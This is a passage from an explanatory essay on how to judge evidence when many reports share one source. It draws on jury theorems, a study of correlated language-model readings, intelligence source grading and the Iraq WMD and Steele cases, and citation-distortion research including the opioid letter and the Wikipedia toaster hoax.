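The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates and does not give a likelihood ratio, so a reader can't raise 3 to the power of 1.8 to find out how strongly ten overlapping reports support a claim about the hotel's owner. For a yes-or-no claim, the reader needs to know how often the sources would all report the same falsehood, and the correlation between pairs of sources doesn't determine that. The formula is still a useful guide to how soon extra sources stop helping.

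### Juries that hear the same evidence

The best-known argument for trusting large numbers of people is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of an 11-person jury is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98%.

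The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that a secret ballot makes jurors' votes independent. The ballot stops jurors from influencing each other's votes, but they all hear the same witnesses, so a lying witness can mislead all of them. Shared assumptions can do the same, and a hot or noisy courtroom can impair everyone's judgment together.

Dietrich and List adapted Condorcet's jury theorem to the case where all jurors have the same evidence. In their model, each juror has a better-than-even chance of interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes practically certain to reach that ideal interpretation, so its chance of reaching the correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Adding jurors will not help if, for example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to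 the crime scene.

Such votes aren't independent. An outsider who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. In Condorcet's model, learning the first ten votes would not change what the outsider expects of the eleventh.

The limit can rule out a conviction. Suppose that the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike, and that guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial. Then even a unanimous verdict justifies at most 90% confidence, however large the jury. A court that required 95% could never convict, even if all ten million jurors in Dietrich and List's example voted "guilty."

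In this case, the whole jury's agreement has a likelihood ratio of at most 9, the ratio of the evidence the jurors heard. Likewise, the eleven pages based on the blog post together provide no more evidence than the post itself, even if every writer read it carefully and found it convincing.

Dietrich and List contrast this with earlier models in which some jurors follow opinion leaders. In those models, dependence usually slows the approach to certainty without preventing it, as long as the votes are not too highly correlated, whereas shared evidence lowers the limit that the majority's accuracy approaches as jurors are added.

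### Counting reports and counting evidence roots

AI systems can now create this problem for themselves when a program sends one document to several agents (language models working on parts of a task) and treats their replies as separate opinions. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) offers a theory of when another reply counts as new evidence. The title borrows from computer security, where a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. An "epistemic Sybil" is a report that adds no information about the question beyond what earlier reports contained, whatever its wording or author. Bara calls the original evidence that reports descend from an "evidence root."

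Bara first proves that no rule based only on the reports can always tell copying from independent confirmation. The proof uses a yes-or-no question with even odds and two sources that are each right 70% of the time and both answer yes. If the second source copied the first, the probability that yes is correct is 70%. If they worked independently, it is about 84%. The reports are identical in both cases, so any rule must give the same probability, which will be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one case. Real reports often, but not always, contain clues to copying, such as shared mistakes.

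Another result is that processing evidence can't add information about the question. All the summaries, translations and rewrites of the blog post together contain no more information about the hotel's owner than the blogger had. A reader can still learn more from several reports with the same root than from the first alone, because one writer may mention a detail that another left out, and a second reading may correct a mistake in the first.

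To find out how much repeated readings add, Bara models the root as a measurement with an error of its own, to which each report adds a separate reading error. With m reports, the variance of the average's error (the average squared error) is:

root's variance + reading variance / m

More reports shrink the second term but not the first. In this model, the effective sample size is exactly the number of independent reports that would be equally informative, where r is the root's share of the total variance.

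Bara checked the theory with simulations in which the two kinds of error were equally large (r = 0.5), using 60,000 runs per setting. One method treated all reports as independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. With a single report, it did. With 32 reports from one root, the range was far too narrow and contained the true value only 38% of the time. Under the formula, those 32 reports are worth 1.9 independent ones. A second method, which accounted for the shared root, stayed at about 95%.

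In another simulation, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of roots. Sixteen reports from 16 roots contained more than three times as much information as 16 from a single root. The method that assumed independence assigned both sets the same amount.

Bara then repeated the comparison in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and had to work out each company's quarterly revenue from three figures. The memos were slightly inaccurate, as a real source might be. When the model read the same memo 32 times and a program treated the answers as independent, the 95% range contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. With 16 answers from 16 separate memos, treating them as independent was correct and did no harm.

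Accounting for shared memos helped a lot, but the range still contained the true revenue as little as 85% of the time. The model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo, and the correlation between its reading errors was about 0.72. Because of this and the error in the memo itself, any number of readings of one memo was worth at most about 1.2 readings of separate memos. Once the calculation included the correlation, the range again contained the true revenue 94–95% of the time. Bara chose this correction after seeing the simpler method fail, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of memos.

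A last test shows that the wording of reports can hide how many sources they came from. A program grouped four reports by the similarity of their explanations to estimate the number of sources. Rewording the explanations changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while basing the reports on four memos instead of one changed it by only 0.04. The rewording was deliberately artificial, so the test shows that the method can fail, but not how often it would fail on ordinary news. All the experiments used one model and one kind of document.

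Even knowing every root would not guarantee independence. Bara points out that two roots may share a source that nobody recorded, and that an operator who knows how the system counts roots has a reason to invent separate ones.

### Witnesses whose stories fit together

Separate reports often confirm different parts of a story, and readers find the story convincing when the parts fit together. Philosophers call this fit coherence. Bovens and Hartmann argue in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003) that coherence should raise confidence only when the sources are independent and at least partly reliable.

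Their example is a murder case with three witnesses. One says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and the third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these statements means little if the witnesses had a chance to agree on a story, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it. Such inference involves no copying or collusion, so comparing the statements might not reveal it.

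For sources that do meet the conditions, Bovens and Hartmann calculate how much the fit matters. With three statements, the probability that all of them are true is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/L + a₂/L² + a₃/L³)

where L is each source's likelihood ratio, a₀ is the probability before any reports that all three statements are true, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the probabilities that exactly one, two or three are false.

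The hotel story has three such parts: the family owns a certain company, the company bought the hotel, and the minister kept the purchase secret. Suppose a different source with a ratio of 3 confirms each part, and the chance that all three were true was 10% before the reports. If the parts can only be true or false together, the probability rises to 75%, the same as if each source had confirmed the whole story. Suppose instead that the chance of exactly one false part was 60%, of two 20%, and of three 10%. The same reports then raise the probability to only 31%, because the sources could easily have given them even if one part was false. Propaganda can contain a single false part, as when the sham think tank added one invented conclusion to a real paper.

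Agreement on an unlikely detail can be especially convincing. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in a book by Bovens and Hartmann, examines how an implausible report from several independent witnesses can earn more confidence than a plausible one. Witnesses who guess or lie separately are unlikely to hit on the same odd detail. If three strangers each say that a family bought the same obscure hotel, out of hundreds, the best explanation may be that the family did buy it. This reasoning fails when the reports share a source, as those about Olena Zelenska and the Cartier jewelry did, because that source supplied the detail to all of them.

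Agreement between sources adds nothing if each source is worthless on its own. A witness who answers by flipping a coin has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a hundred such witnesses also have a combined ratio of 1. Several philosophers have proved more general versions of this point, known as the impossibility theorems. Poston (2021) writes in *Coherence & Confirmation* that most readers take them to show that each report must support a claim on its own before agreement between reports can add anything. Poston, however, sees limits to what the theorems establish.

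### Derived reports whose authors checked the claim

A report that derives from another can still add evidence if its author checked the claim. Suppose a writer finds the hotel story on the blog and calls the hotel's staff, then publishes 80% of the time if the story is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Given the blog post, this second report has a likelihood ratio of 2. Together, the two reports have a ratio of 6, which raises the reader's probability from 10% to 40%. An unchecked copy would have left it at 25%, and an independent report with a ratio of 3 would have raised it to 50%.

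A better check can make a derived report more valuable than an ordinary independent one. If only 8% of false stories got past the writer's calls, the ratio would be 10 and the probability would reach 77%. The newspaper reporter's visit to the register is this kind of check.

The value of a check depends on where the writer looked. Calling the blogger would prevent misquotation, but the blogger would probably repeat the story whether or not it was true. Two reporters who look up the same entry in the register can catch each other's misreadings but not an error the clerk made in the entry.

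The philosopher François Claveau describes a similar case in physics, in which two experiments tested whether neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, can travel faster than light. The OPERA experiment had seemed to find that they could, and a second experiment, ICARUS, provided a partly independent check. Both used the same neutrino beam from the CERN laboratory, so a fault in the beam's timing could have misled both. But each had its own detector, and ICARUS found no neutrinos traveling faster than light. The OPERA team traced its result largely to a loose cable in its own equipment, an error that a second detector could expose.

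A language model's rewrite can also be something between a copy and a check. Bara notes that a model prompted only to paraphrase a report may correct it using its training data. The correction would be new information, but it might come from a page the same campaign planted in that data.

Published articles often leave out the details needed to choose a ratio. A writer who credits a story to "local media" may have spent a week checking it or five minutes rewording it.

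## Tracing a report to its origin: the practice of intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies depend on informants and foreign partners, who often pass on what someone else told them. To avoid counting the same information twice, an analyst can trace reports in this order:

1. Find out who had direct access to the fact, such as a person who saw the document or attended the meeting.
2. Record everyone who passed the information on, and what each of them might have changed.
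3. Check whether the paths behind different reports meet at one person, document or organization.
4. Grade the source and the information separately.
5. If a source turns out to be unreliable, reopen every judgment that relied on it.

In the hotel story, the people who arranged the sale and the clerk who registered it had direct access to the facts. The blogger may have spoken to one of them, or to nobody who knew about the sale.

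Information can change each time someone passes it on. In *From Unreliable Sources*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker measures reliability by how much of the original information survives. If an informant preserves 90% of what they hear, but heard it from someone who preserved only 50%, then 45% of the original is left. An analyst can therefore tell little about a report from the informant's good record without knowing where the informant got it.

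To find out whether two reports share an origin, analysts look at who could have talked to whom. Phone records and location data may show that two informants were in contact. Differences in style and small contradictions between their reports suggest that they worked separately, though a careful forger may add some on purpose. Informants who are hostile to each other are less likely than friends to have shared information.

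Tucker warns in particular about the "bottleneck," a single source who claims to speak for a network of informants. In Graham Greene's novel *Our Man in Havana*, a vacuum cleaner salesman is paid for a network of agents he invented. An agency that never asks for proof that the agents exist will mistake one person's inventions for agreement among many.

Informants can also tell the same falsehood without contacting each other, because they want the same thing. The losing side in a civil war often wants a foreign army to step in, so its members tend to tell foreigners that the enemy is weak and that invaders would be welcome. Israeli intelligence heard this from Maronite Christians before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982. Tracing who talked to whom would not expose this problem, so the analyst also has to ask whether the informants would have told the same story if it were false.

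### Grading the source and the information

The British Admiralty's naval intelligence division developed the best-known grading system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. The system uses a letter to grade the source and a number to grade the information.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
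| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The grades F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst grades. A report from a new informant about a hotel nobody had mentioned before would get F6. Analysts should choose the letter and the number separately, because even a good source can repeat a false rumor, and a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular report is true.

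The top information grade depends on independent confirmation. Under NATO's 2003 standard, an analyst may give a 1 only if it is certain that the report comes from a different source than the existing information, so reprints of the blog post could never receive a 1. An analyst who can't guarantee independence may still give a 2 if the "quantity and quality of previous reports" make the information likely enough. Coordinated flooding can exploit this rule because an operator can supply the quantity.

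Even the rule for a 1 has a gap, because two bloggers who had each met the same operative would be different sources with the same origin. In 2019, Daniel Irwin and the psychologist David Mandel criticized the standard for not distinguishing people who witnessed something from people who heard about it. An analyst needs that distinction to spot such a case.

Grades 3 to 5 depend on how well a report fits what the agency already believes, so a true but surprising report can get a poor grade. Relying on existing beliefs is dangerous, as when Israeli intelligence ignored informants who warned that Egypt planned to attack in 1973.

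The letter grade for a source's reliability has problems too. A record of accurate reports about troop movements may be little evidence of what an informant knows about a weapons program. An enemy can also build up an informant's record with true but unimportant reports, then use the informant to plant a damaging lie.

Tucker's main objection is that the system never combines the two grades. A grade of B2 hints roughly at the two numbers that Bayes' rule multiplies, the odds before the report and the report's likelihood ratio, but gives no instruction for combining them. The system also makes it easy to count evidence twice. An analyst may give a report a 1 because earlier reports agree with it, and a reader may then add those earlier reports as further support.

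### How consistently analysts use the grades

Analysts reportedly grade most reports B2. Irwin and Mandel suggest that B2 is the "accountability sweet spot" because it makes the information look valuable without making the analyst look gullible. A 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace found that graders mostly paired matching ranks, such as A1, B2 and C3. This pattern suggests that graders let one grade decide the other, though good sources may simply provide better information.

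Readers of the grades are inconsistent as well. In 1975, Michael Samet had US Army captains choose which of two camps was more likely to come under attack, based on reports with different grades. The captains also estimated a probability for each combination of grades. In a third of cases, the probabilities contradicted the earlier choice or did not distinguish between the two camps.

In experiments published in 2023, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues showed analysts the same grades twice. The analysts' estimates of accuracy seemed to vary more when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5, than when they matched. A larger follow-up with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the general public used a different measure of inconsistency and did not find this pattern. The pattern also disappeared from the older data under the new measure, so it may have come from the original scoring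 method.

The follow-up did find that analysts ranked the grades differently depending on the question. They considered E1 information, which is confirmed but comes from an unreliable source, more likely to be accurate than A5 information, yet they rated the A5 information as more trustworthy. They saw only the grades, and the content of real reports might have helped them. Still, an agency can't assume that everyone who reads "A5" will give the report the same weight.

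### What US analysts must record

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe their sources in writing. Its Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, took its current form in 2015. Analysts must add an endnote wherever they cite a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote should refer to the "most original source" that presents the information in a usable form, much as a scholar should cite the original study instead of a later paper that mentions it.

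Analysts must also describe anything important about a source's quality, such as whether it had access to the facts, what its motives are and whether it might be part of a deception. ODNI encourages, but does not require, a summary of all the sources, including which ones "are meaningfully corroborative or conflicting." An analyst would use this summary to report that eleven of the twelve hotel stories came from one blog post. However, the directive contains no test for deciding whether sources are independent.

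Because web pages can change or disappear, the agency must normally keep a record of any it cites for at least a year. In an emergency, it may send out an analysis without full sourcing, but it must issue a sourced version within 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists lists a companion standard from December 2024 on citing publicly available information.

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), governs how analysts express their conclusions. "Likely," for example, means a probability of 55–80%. Analysts state their confidence in a separate sentence. That confidence depends partly on the quantity and quality of their sources. They might write that the minister's family likely owns the hotel, and then that their confidence is low because all their information comes from one blogger. They must also separate information from assumptions, consider other explanations and explain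 any change from earlier judgments.

Good rules don't guarantee good practice. *Curing Analytic Pathologies* (Cooper, 2005) blamed the failures before the Iraq war on ingrained agency habits that reorganization would not fix. The cases below, two from before the directives and one from after, show what can happen when nobody traces a claim to its origin.

### Curveball and the mobile weapons plants

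Curveball was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which issued almost 100 reports based on it.

In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described to the UN Security Council an eyewitness, Curveball, and three other sources who seemed to confirm his claim. In 2005, the presidential commission that investigated US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission) reported that the agencies' judgment about the mobile plants had rested almost entirely on Curveball, who was the source of the hundred reports.

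The other sources had not copied Curveball, but they were unreliable. The Defense Intelligence Agency identified one of them, an Iraqi major, as a fabricator in May 2002 and issued a notice, but analysts were using his information again within months. Another source took back his story after the war.

American officials could not question Curveball properly before the invasion because German intelligence controlled access to him. When CIA officers questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the contradictions in his account, and the agencies withdrew his reports. He had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started working on the mobile plants. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had made up the story.

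Analysts could check Curveball's account without interviewing him. Before the war, satellite images of one site showed a wall where he said vehicles drove in and out. Analysts guessed that the Iraqis had built it to deceive them. Employment records would have been harder to get, but a chart of who had told whom would have immediately shown how much depended on a source the CIA had not questioned.

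Tucker argues that the amount of detail in Curveball's account helped to persuade the agencies, when it should have made them more cautious. The claim that Iraq had mobile plants in particular places is less likely to be true than the claim that it had banned weapons somewhere, because it requires more things to be true. Such detail is strong evidence only when independent witnesses agree on it, as the three strangers did when they named the same obscure hotel. Coming from Curveball alone, it did not show that the plants existed.

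It is less clear whether anyone directed Curveball. The WMD Commission reported that CIA investigators found no evidence that anyone had, including the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. But the major had come through that group, and Tucker thinks that tracing the testimony about Iraqi weapons would probably have led to political organizations in the West.

### The Niger uranium documents

By November 2002, the American, British and French governments seemed to agree that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Between October 2001 and March 2002, the CIA had issued three reports about a deal for Niger to supply Iraq with uranium. In September 2002, the British government published a claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. In November, a French official told the US State Department that France also had information about an attempted purchase from Niger.

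In 2004, the US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that much of this agreement had a common origin. All three CIA reports came from the same foreign intelligence service, later identified as Italy's, and relied on forged documents. In March 2003, the US learned that France had based its assessment on the same documents. The French statement had looked like confirmation only because the Americans did not know its source.

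An Italian journalist gave copies of the documents to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. A State Department analyst soon suspected they were forged, but the US did not give them to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, until February 2003. The inspectors established within a few weeks that the documents were fake. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

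Checking the names in the documents would have exposed the forgery, but to discover the shared origin, US officials would have had to ask whether the French had their own informant or had relied on papers from elsewhere. That question would have mattered even if the documents had been genuine, because several governments could still have had no other source. Exposing the forgery also did not prove that Britain had no other evidence.

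The Butler review, an official British inquiry published in July 2004, found the government's claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa "well-founded." It reported that Britain had intelligence from several sources indicating that Iraqi officials visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium. According to the review, the government did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment.

American officials reached a different conclusion. The CIA decided in June 2003 that it no longer had enough other evidence to say that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for banned weapons after the invasion, found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. Iraqi officials acknowledged the 1999 visit but said their envoy had gone to invite Niger's president to Baghdad.

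Both sides therefore accept that the visit happened and disagree mostly about its purpose. Several sources could confirm the visit even if only one knew, or guessed, what the envoy wanted. Lord Butler's committee saw the British intelligence, but the public did not, so outsiders can't tell how many of the "several sources" had direct knowledge of the purpose.

### Steele's reporting and the Yahoo News article

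In October 2016 the FBI asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The application described Page's earlier contacts with Russian intelligence officers. It also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. A research firm had hired Steele with money from Hillary Clinton's campaign and the Democratic Party.

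Steele reported that Page had secretly met two powerful Russians in Moscow. The application also cited a Yahoo News article from September 23, 2016, which said that US officials were looking into meetings with the same two men. A reader could easily have taken the article as separate support for Steele's report.

Steele was one of the article's sources. The research firm had arranged for him to brief reporters, and the article quoted a "well-placed Western intelligence source." The FBI told the court that it did not believe Steele had given the information directly to the press. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found that this statement had no proper basis. The FBI had assumed that Steele shared his election research only with the bureau and the firm that hired him, but its own file showed that he had also given information to the State Department.

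The bureau stopped using Steele as a source in November 2016, after he talked to a reporter from another publication. It still repeated the statement about the Yahoo article when it applied to extend the surveillance in 2017. The bureau might have settled the question by asking Steele about the article. In 2017, he acknowledged in a London court case that he had briefed Yahoo News.

In 2018, members of the House Intelligence Committee disagreed about why the article was in the application. Republicans said the FBI had used it to corroborate Steele. Democrats replied that the FBI had cited it to tell the court about Page's public denials. Whatever the FBI's reason, the judge needed to know that both accounts of the meetings came from Steele.

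Steele had no direct access to the meetings either. His main informant had collected stories from a network of contacts. When the FBI interviewed the informant in January 2017, he described some of the material as hearsay and contradicted parts of Steele's reports. The FBI told the court that the informant had been truthful and cooperative, but left out the contradictions.

The FBI had a procedure for checking facts in such applications, but for an informant's claims it mainly required proof that the informant had made them. An application could therefore pass the check if it accurately quoted a false report. The Justice Department later concluded that at least the last two of the four applications lacked a sufficient basis.

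### When secrecy hides a shared source

Tracing a report to its origin conflicts with agencies' need to conceal their sources, since an informant may die if the wrong person learns who they are. Concealment makes it harder to notice that a "European official" in one report and a "former intelligence officer" in another are the same person. Foreign partners hide their informants too, so an analyst may have no way to trace a report past the partner.

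*Analysis*, a chapter of the WMD Commission's 2005 report, accepted the need to protect sources but warned that secrecy had begun to hide the analysis as well. It recommended including careful sourcing in finished intelligence and letting officials with the right clearance read the underlying reports whenever possible. A vague label such as "diplomatic reporting" did not give them enough information to judge a claim.

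The commission also proposed an electronic system for dealing with discredited sources. It would flag a withdrawn report and every analysis that cited it. Lawyers have long had databases that work this way for court decisions. With such a system, analysts who used the Iraqi major's information would have seen a warning wherever it appeared.

Flags work only if someone has already recorded the links. Directive 206 helps because the endnotes it requires include a document identifier, which can sometimes remain in less secret versions of an analysis after other details are removed. A reader could then see that two analyses cite the same report without learning who supplied it. But two reports from the same informant may have different identifiers, so someone with full access would still have to compare the informants and tell other readers that the reports share an origin.

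The public usually doesn't see the sourcing behind an analysis, because ODNI requires agencies to remove that information before they publish. A chatbot that retrieves the published version may find a confident conclusion from a respected agency but have no way to trace it to its sources.

### Two sources in a newsroom

Many newsrooms relied on some of the same exiles in their prewar coverage of Iraqi weapons. These newsrooms use a two-source rule, which requires a reporter who hears something from one confidential source to get it from a second before publishing. The rule became famous through the *Washington Post*'s Watergate reporting in the 1970s. It protects against a single liar or a simple misunderstanding, but two officials who read the same mistaken memo would satisfy it.

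The Associated Press, a news agency whose stories appear in many other outlets, generally wants more than one source for anonymous information. It makes an exception when an authoritative source provides enough detail to put the information's accuracy beyond question, though Curveball is a reason to be wary of doing so. The source must also be in a position to have direct knowledge, and the story must explain why the source is anonymous, which gives readers at least part of what an intelligence analyst would record.

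An error in December 2017 showed how hard it is to recognize shared sources from outside. CNN reported that Donald Trump Jr. had received an email on September 4, 2016, offering access to hacked documents from WikiLeaks before they were public. CNN relied on two sources who had seen the email. CBS News and NBC News also reported that they had confirmed the story. The email was actually sent on September 14, when the documents were already public.

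None of the networks named its sources, so viewers could not tell whether the later reports came from different people or the same ones. Even if the sources were different people, they might all have relied on the same mistaken description of the email. The *Washington Post* established the correct date by obtaining a copy of the email.

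## Following citations back to the evidence

Unlike reporters with confidential sources, scholars normally cite a source for each claim they borrow. A reader can follow these citations from paper to paper until they find the original measurement or discover that nobody made one.

The references form a directed graph in which each node is a paper that states the claim, and each arrow runs from a paper to another that it cites in support. The graph leaves out citations that serve other purposes, such as crediting a method. To build the graph, a researcher collects every paper that states the claim, copies out the relevant sentences and their references, and reads each paper to see whether it contains its own data on the claim. Papers that do are called data nodes, while the rest only repeat the claim, even if they appear in good journals.

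Suppose twenty papers state that an herbal extract lowers blood pressure.

| Papers | Content | Cited for the claim | Routes from each paper to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Measurements | Nothing | – |
| 3 | Review | Paper 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Review | Papers 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Review | Papers 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 6 to 10 | Mention the claim in passing | Papers 4 and 5 | 5 |
| 11 to 20 | Mention the claim in passing | Paper 5 | 3 |

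The twenty papers rest on two sets of measurements, or only one if both teams studied the same patients. There are 25 citations and 61 different routes down to the data, 48 of which run through paper 5. Citing paper 5 in another paper would add three more routes but no evidence.

Following citations leads only to papers that someone has cited. If another team measured blood pressure and found no effect, but no one cited its paper, the researcher won't find it this way. The researcher therefore also has to search for data directly.

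### Beta amyloid in muscle

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the citations behind a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibers produce beta amyloid, a protein known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibers. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed whether the protein or its precursors were abnormally present in the muscle. Those papers contained 675 citations on the question, of which 636 supported the claim, 21 were critical and 18 were neutral. The supporting citations formed 220,553 paths from one paper to another.

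Only ten of the papers reported data that bore directly on the claim. Four supported it, all from the same laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. That leaves about three sets of supporting data. The four papers also didn't count how many fibers were affected, and their reagents didn't reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the protein it comes from. A laboratory that keeps using an unreliable reagent can repeat the same mistake in every paper.

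The other six data papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28. The remaining seven patients had five or fewer, out of the thousands of fibers in a typical biopsy. Two more of the six papers, from the laboratory behind the supporting papers, reported that related molecules also appeared in other muscle diseases.

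Greenberg then used a method like the ones search engines use to find the ten papers with the most authority in the network. These were the four supporting data papers, five papers on animal or cell experiments, and one review. None of the six critical papers was among them. Three kinds of distortion had produced this result.

Citation bias is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to data, and the six critical papers received 6%. Two of the neglected papers came from the favored laboratory, so hostility to a rival laboratory can't explain the bias. One of these two was never again cited for its data by its own authors, though they cited other data papers on beta amyloid 104 times. When Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim also acknowledged comparable critical papers, five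 of the six gained authority.

Amplification is the growth of support through citations to papers that contain no data on the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supporting citations rose sevenfold and the number of supporting paths 777-fold. Paths multiply quickly because each paper that cites a review adds a new path for every existing path that starts at the review. One review lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by a single research group lay on 95%.

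Greenberg uses "invention" for several ways in which citing creates a fact. One paper found the protein or its precursor in none of the fibers of three patients and in a "few fibres" of two others. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, though it implied the opposite, and over ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supporting paths. Other papers stated as established that beta amyloid builds up before other damage appears, while citing papers that had only suggested it. Of the 37 citations for this idea, nine led to papers that didn't mention the order of events. Some papers also cited brief conference abstracts as if they were full papers, or announced experimental results in their titles but reported no such experiment.

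The distortions also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg obtained nine proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found bias or invention in eight.

The study measured belief in the claim, which could still be true. Deciding what a sentence implies takes judgment, and a colleague checked the extracted text for only 17% of the papers, though these included all the data papers. The count of data papers is harder to dispute than the labels. The pattern could have arisen without a plot. Greenberg suggests that many authors may not have known about the critical data, since no review mentioned them.

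### A five-sentence letter about opioids

Besides counting data nodes, a reader needs to check that the data address the question at hand. In January 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received a narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients.

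In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) found 608 citations of the 1980 letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters that the journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers read each citation and judged that 439 papers (72.2%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and that 491 (80.8%) didn't mention that the patients it described were in hospital.

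That omission changed what the letter appeared to support. Doctors were prescribing opioids for long-term use at home, but the letter contains no information about how long its patients took the drugs or what happened after they left the hospital. David Juurlink, who led the 2017 analysis, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases. Anyone tracing a citation therefore has to compare the claim in the citing paper with the claim in its source, including which people each covers and under what conditions.

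Juurlink called the letter the key piece of literature that helped manufacturers reassure doctors. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, thought the letter alone was unlikely to have had a profound effect on care. The citation counts can't settle this because they don't show what doctors read or prescribed.

Some medical claims have no data behind them. "Pseudoaddiction" is the idea that patients who seek opioids may be undertreated for pain rather than addicted. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that had discussed the concept by 2014, none of which had tested it empirically.

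### The man who didn't invent the toaster

In February 2012, a student named Alex edited Wikipedia's article on the toaster to say that his friend Alan MacMasters had invented it in Edinburgh in 1893. He had made this up during a lecture. The *Daily Mirror* soon listed the toaster among great British inventions and credited MacMasters. A year later, Alex wrote a Wikipedia biography of the supposed inventor, illustrated with a doctored photo of himself. He told the BBC, in *Alan MacMasters*, that when the media repeated his made-up claims, he cited their stories in the biography as evidence.

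More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor, and a Scottish government website listed the electric toaster as an example of the nation's inventiveness. The hoax lasted until 2022, when a 15-year-old pupil noticed that the photo looked edited. Nobody had caught it by following the references, which led to real newspapers and books.

This is circular reporting, which forms a loop in a graph. Loops are rare in scholarship because a paper can usually cite only work that already exists, but a web page can change after others have copied it. Treating each dated version of a page as a separate node removes the loop. The later biography then leads to a newspaper, and the newspaper leads to the 2012 version of the toaster article, which leads to no source. This is feasible because Wikipedia keeps its old versions. Linking the newspaper to the toaster article is the difficult step, because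 a journalist who takes a fact from Wikipedia may not mention it.

Dates can help fill that gap. *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014) quotes a *New Yorker* report about another joke, in which a teenager added "Brazilian aardvark" to Wikipedia as a name for the coati, a relative of the raccoon. A Google search found no use of the name before that edit in July 2008, yet the Wikipedia article later cited a 2010 *Telegraph* story as support. The lack of earlier mentions is strong evidence against a supposedly common name, but it would be weaker evidence against a fact from the 1890s, which might exist only on paper. For the toaster, the BBC asked collectors and museum curators, who pointed to a patent application that Frank Shailor made in 1909.

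### Missing references and planted links

A data node on the web is a page whose author gathered evidence, for example by interviewing a witness or obtaining a document. The report based on the property register is a data node. The blog post about the minister's hotel is one only if the blogger spoke to someone or saw something.

Software can easily build citation graphs of scholarly papers because references follow a standard form. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* describes a vocabulary for recording citations in machine-readable form, so software can combine the reference lists of several papers into a network. News stories rarely include a reference list. An uncredited rewrite of the blog post cites nothing, so it looks like an original report and makes the evidence seem more extensive than it is. It is safer to count a page as an original source only if it explains how its author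 learned the information. Comparing the wording of pages can recover some of the missing citations.

A page can also have many links that add no evidence. An operator with hundreds of sites can link any page to any other, and outsiders add more links, as they did for the Pravda network. These links would raise a page's score on a measure of authority like Greenberg's, but they don't change the number of data nodes, because a thousand new links to the blog post still lead to one blogger. To raise that number, an operator has to invent evidence, such as a fake witness, or link to a real document that doesn't contain the claim. A tracer can expose the false link by opening the document, but still has to find out whether the witness exists.

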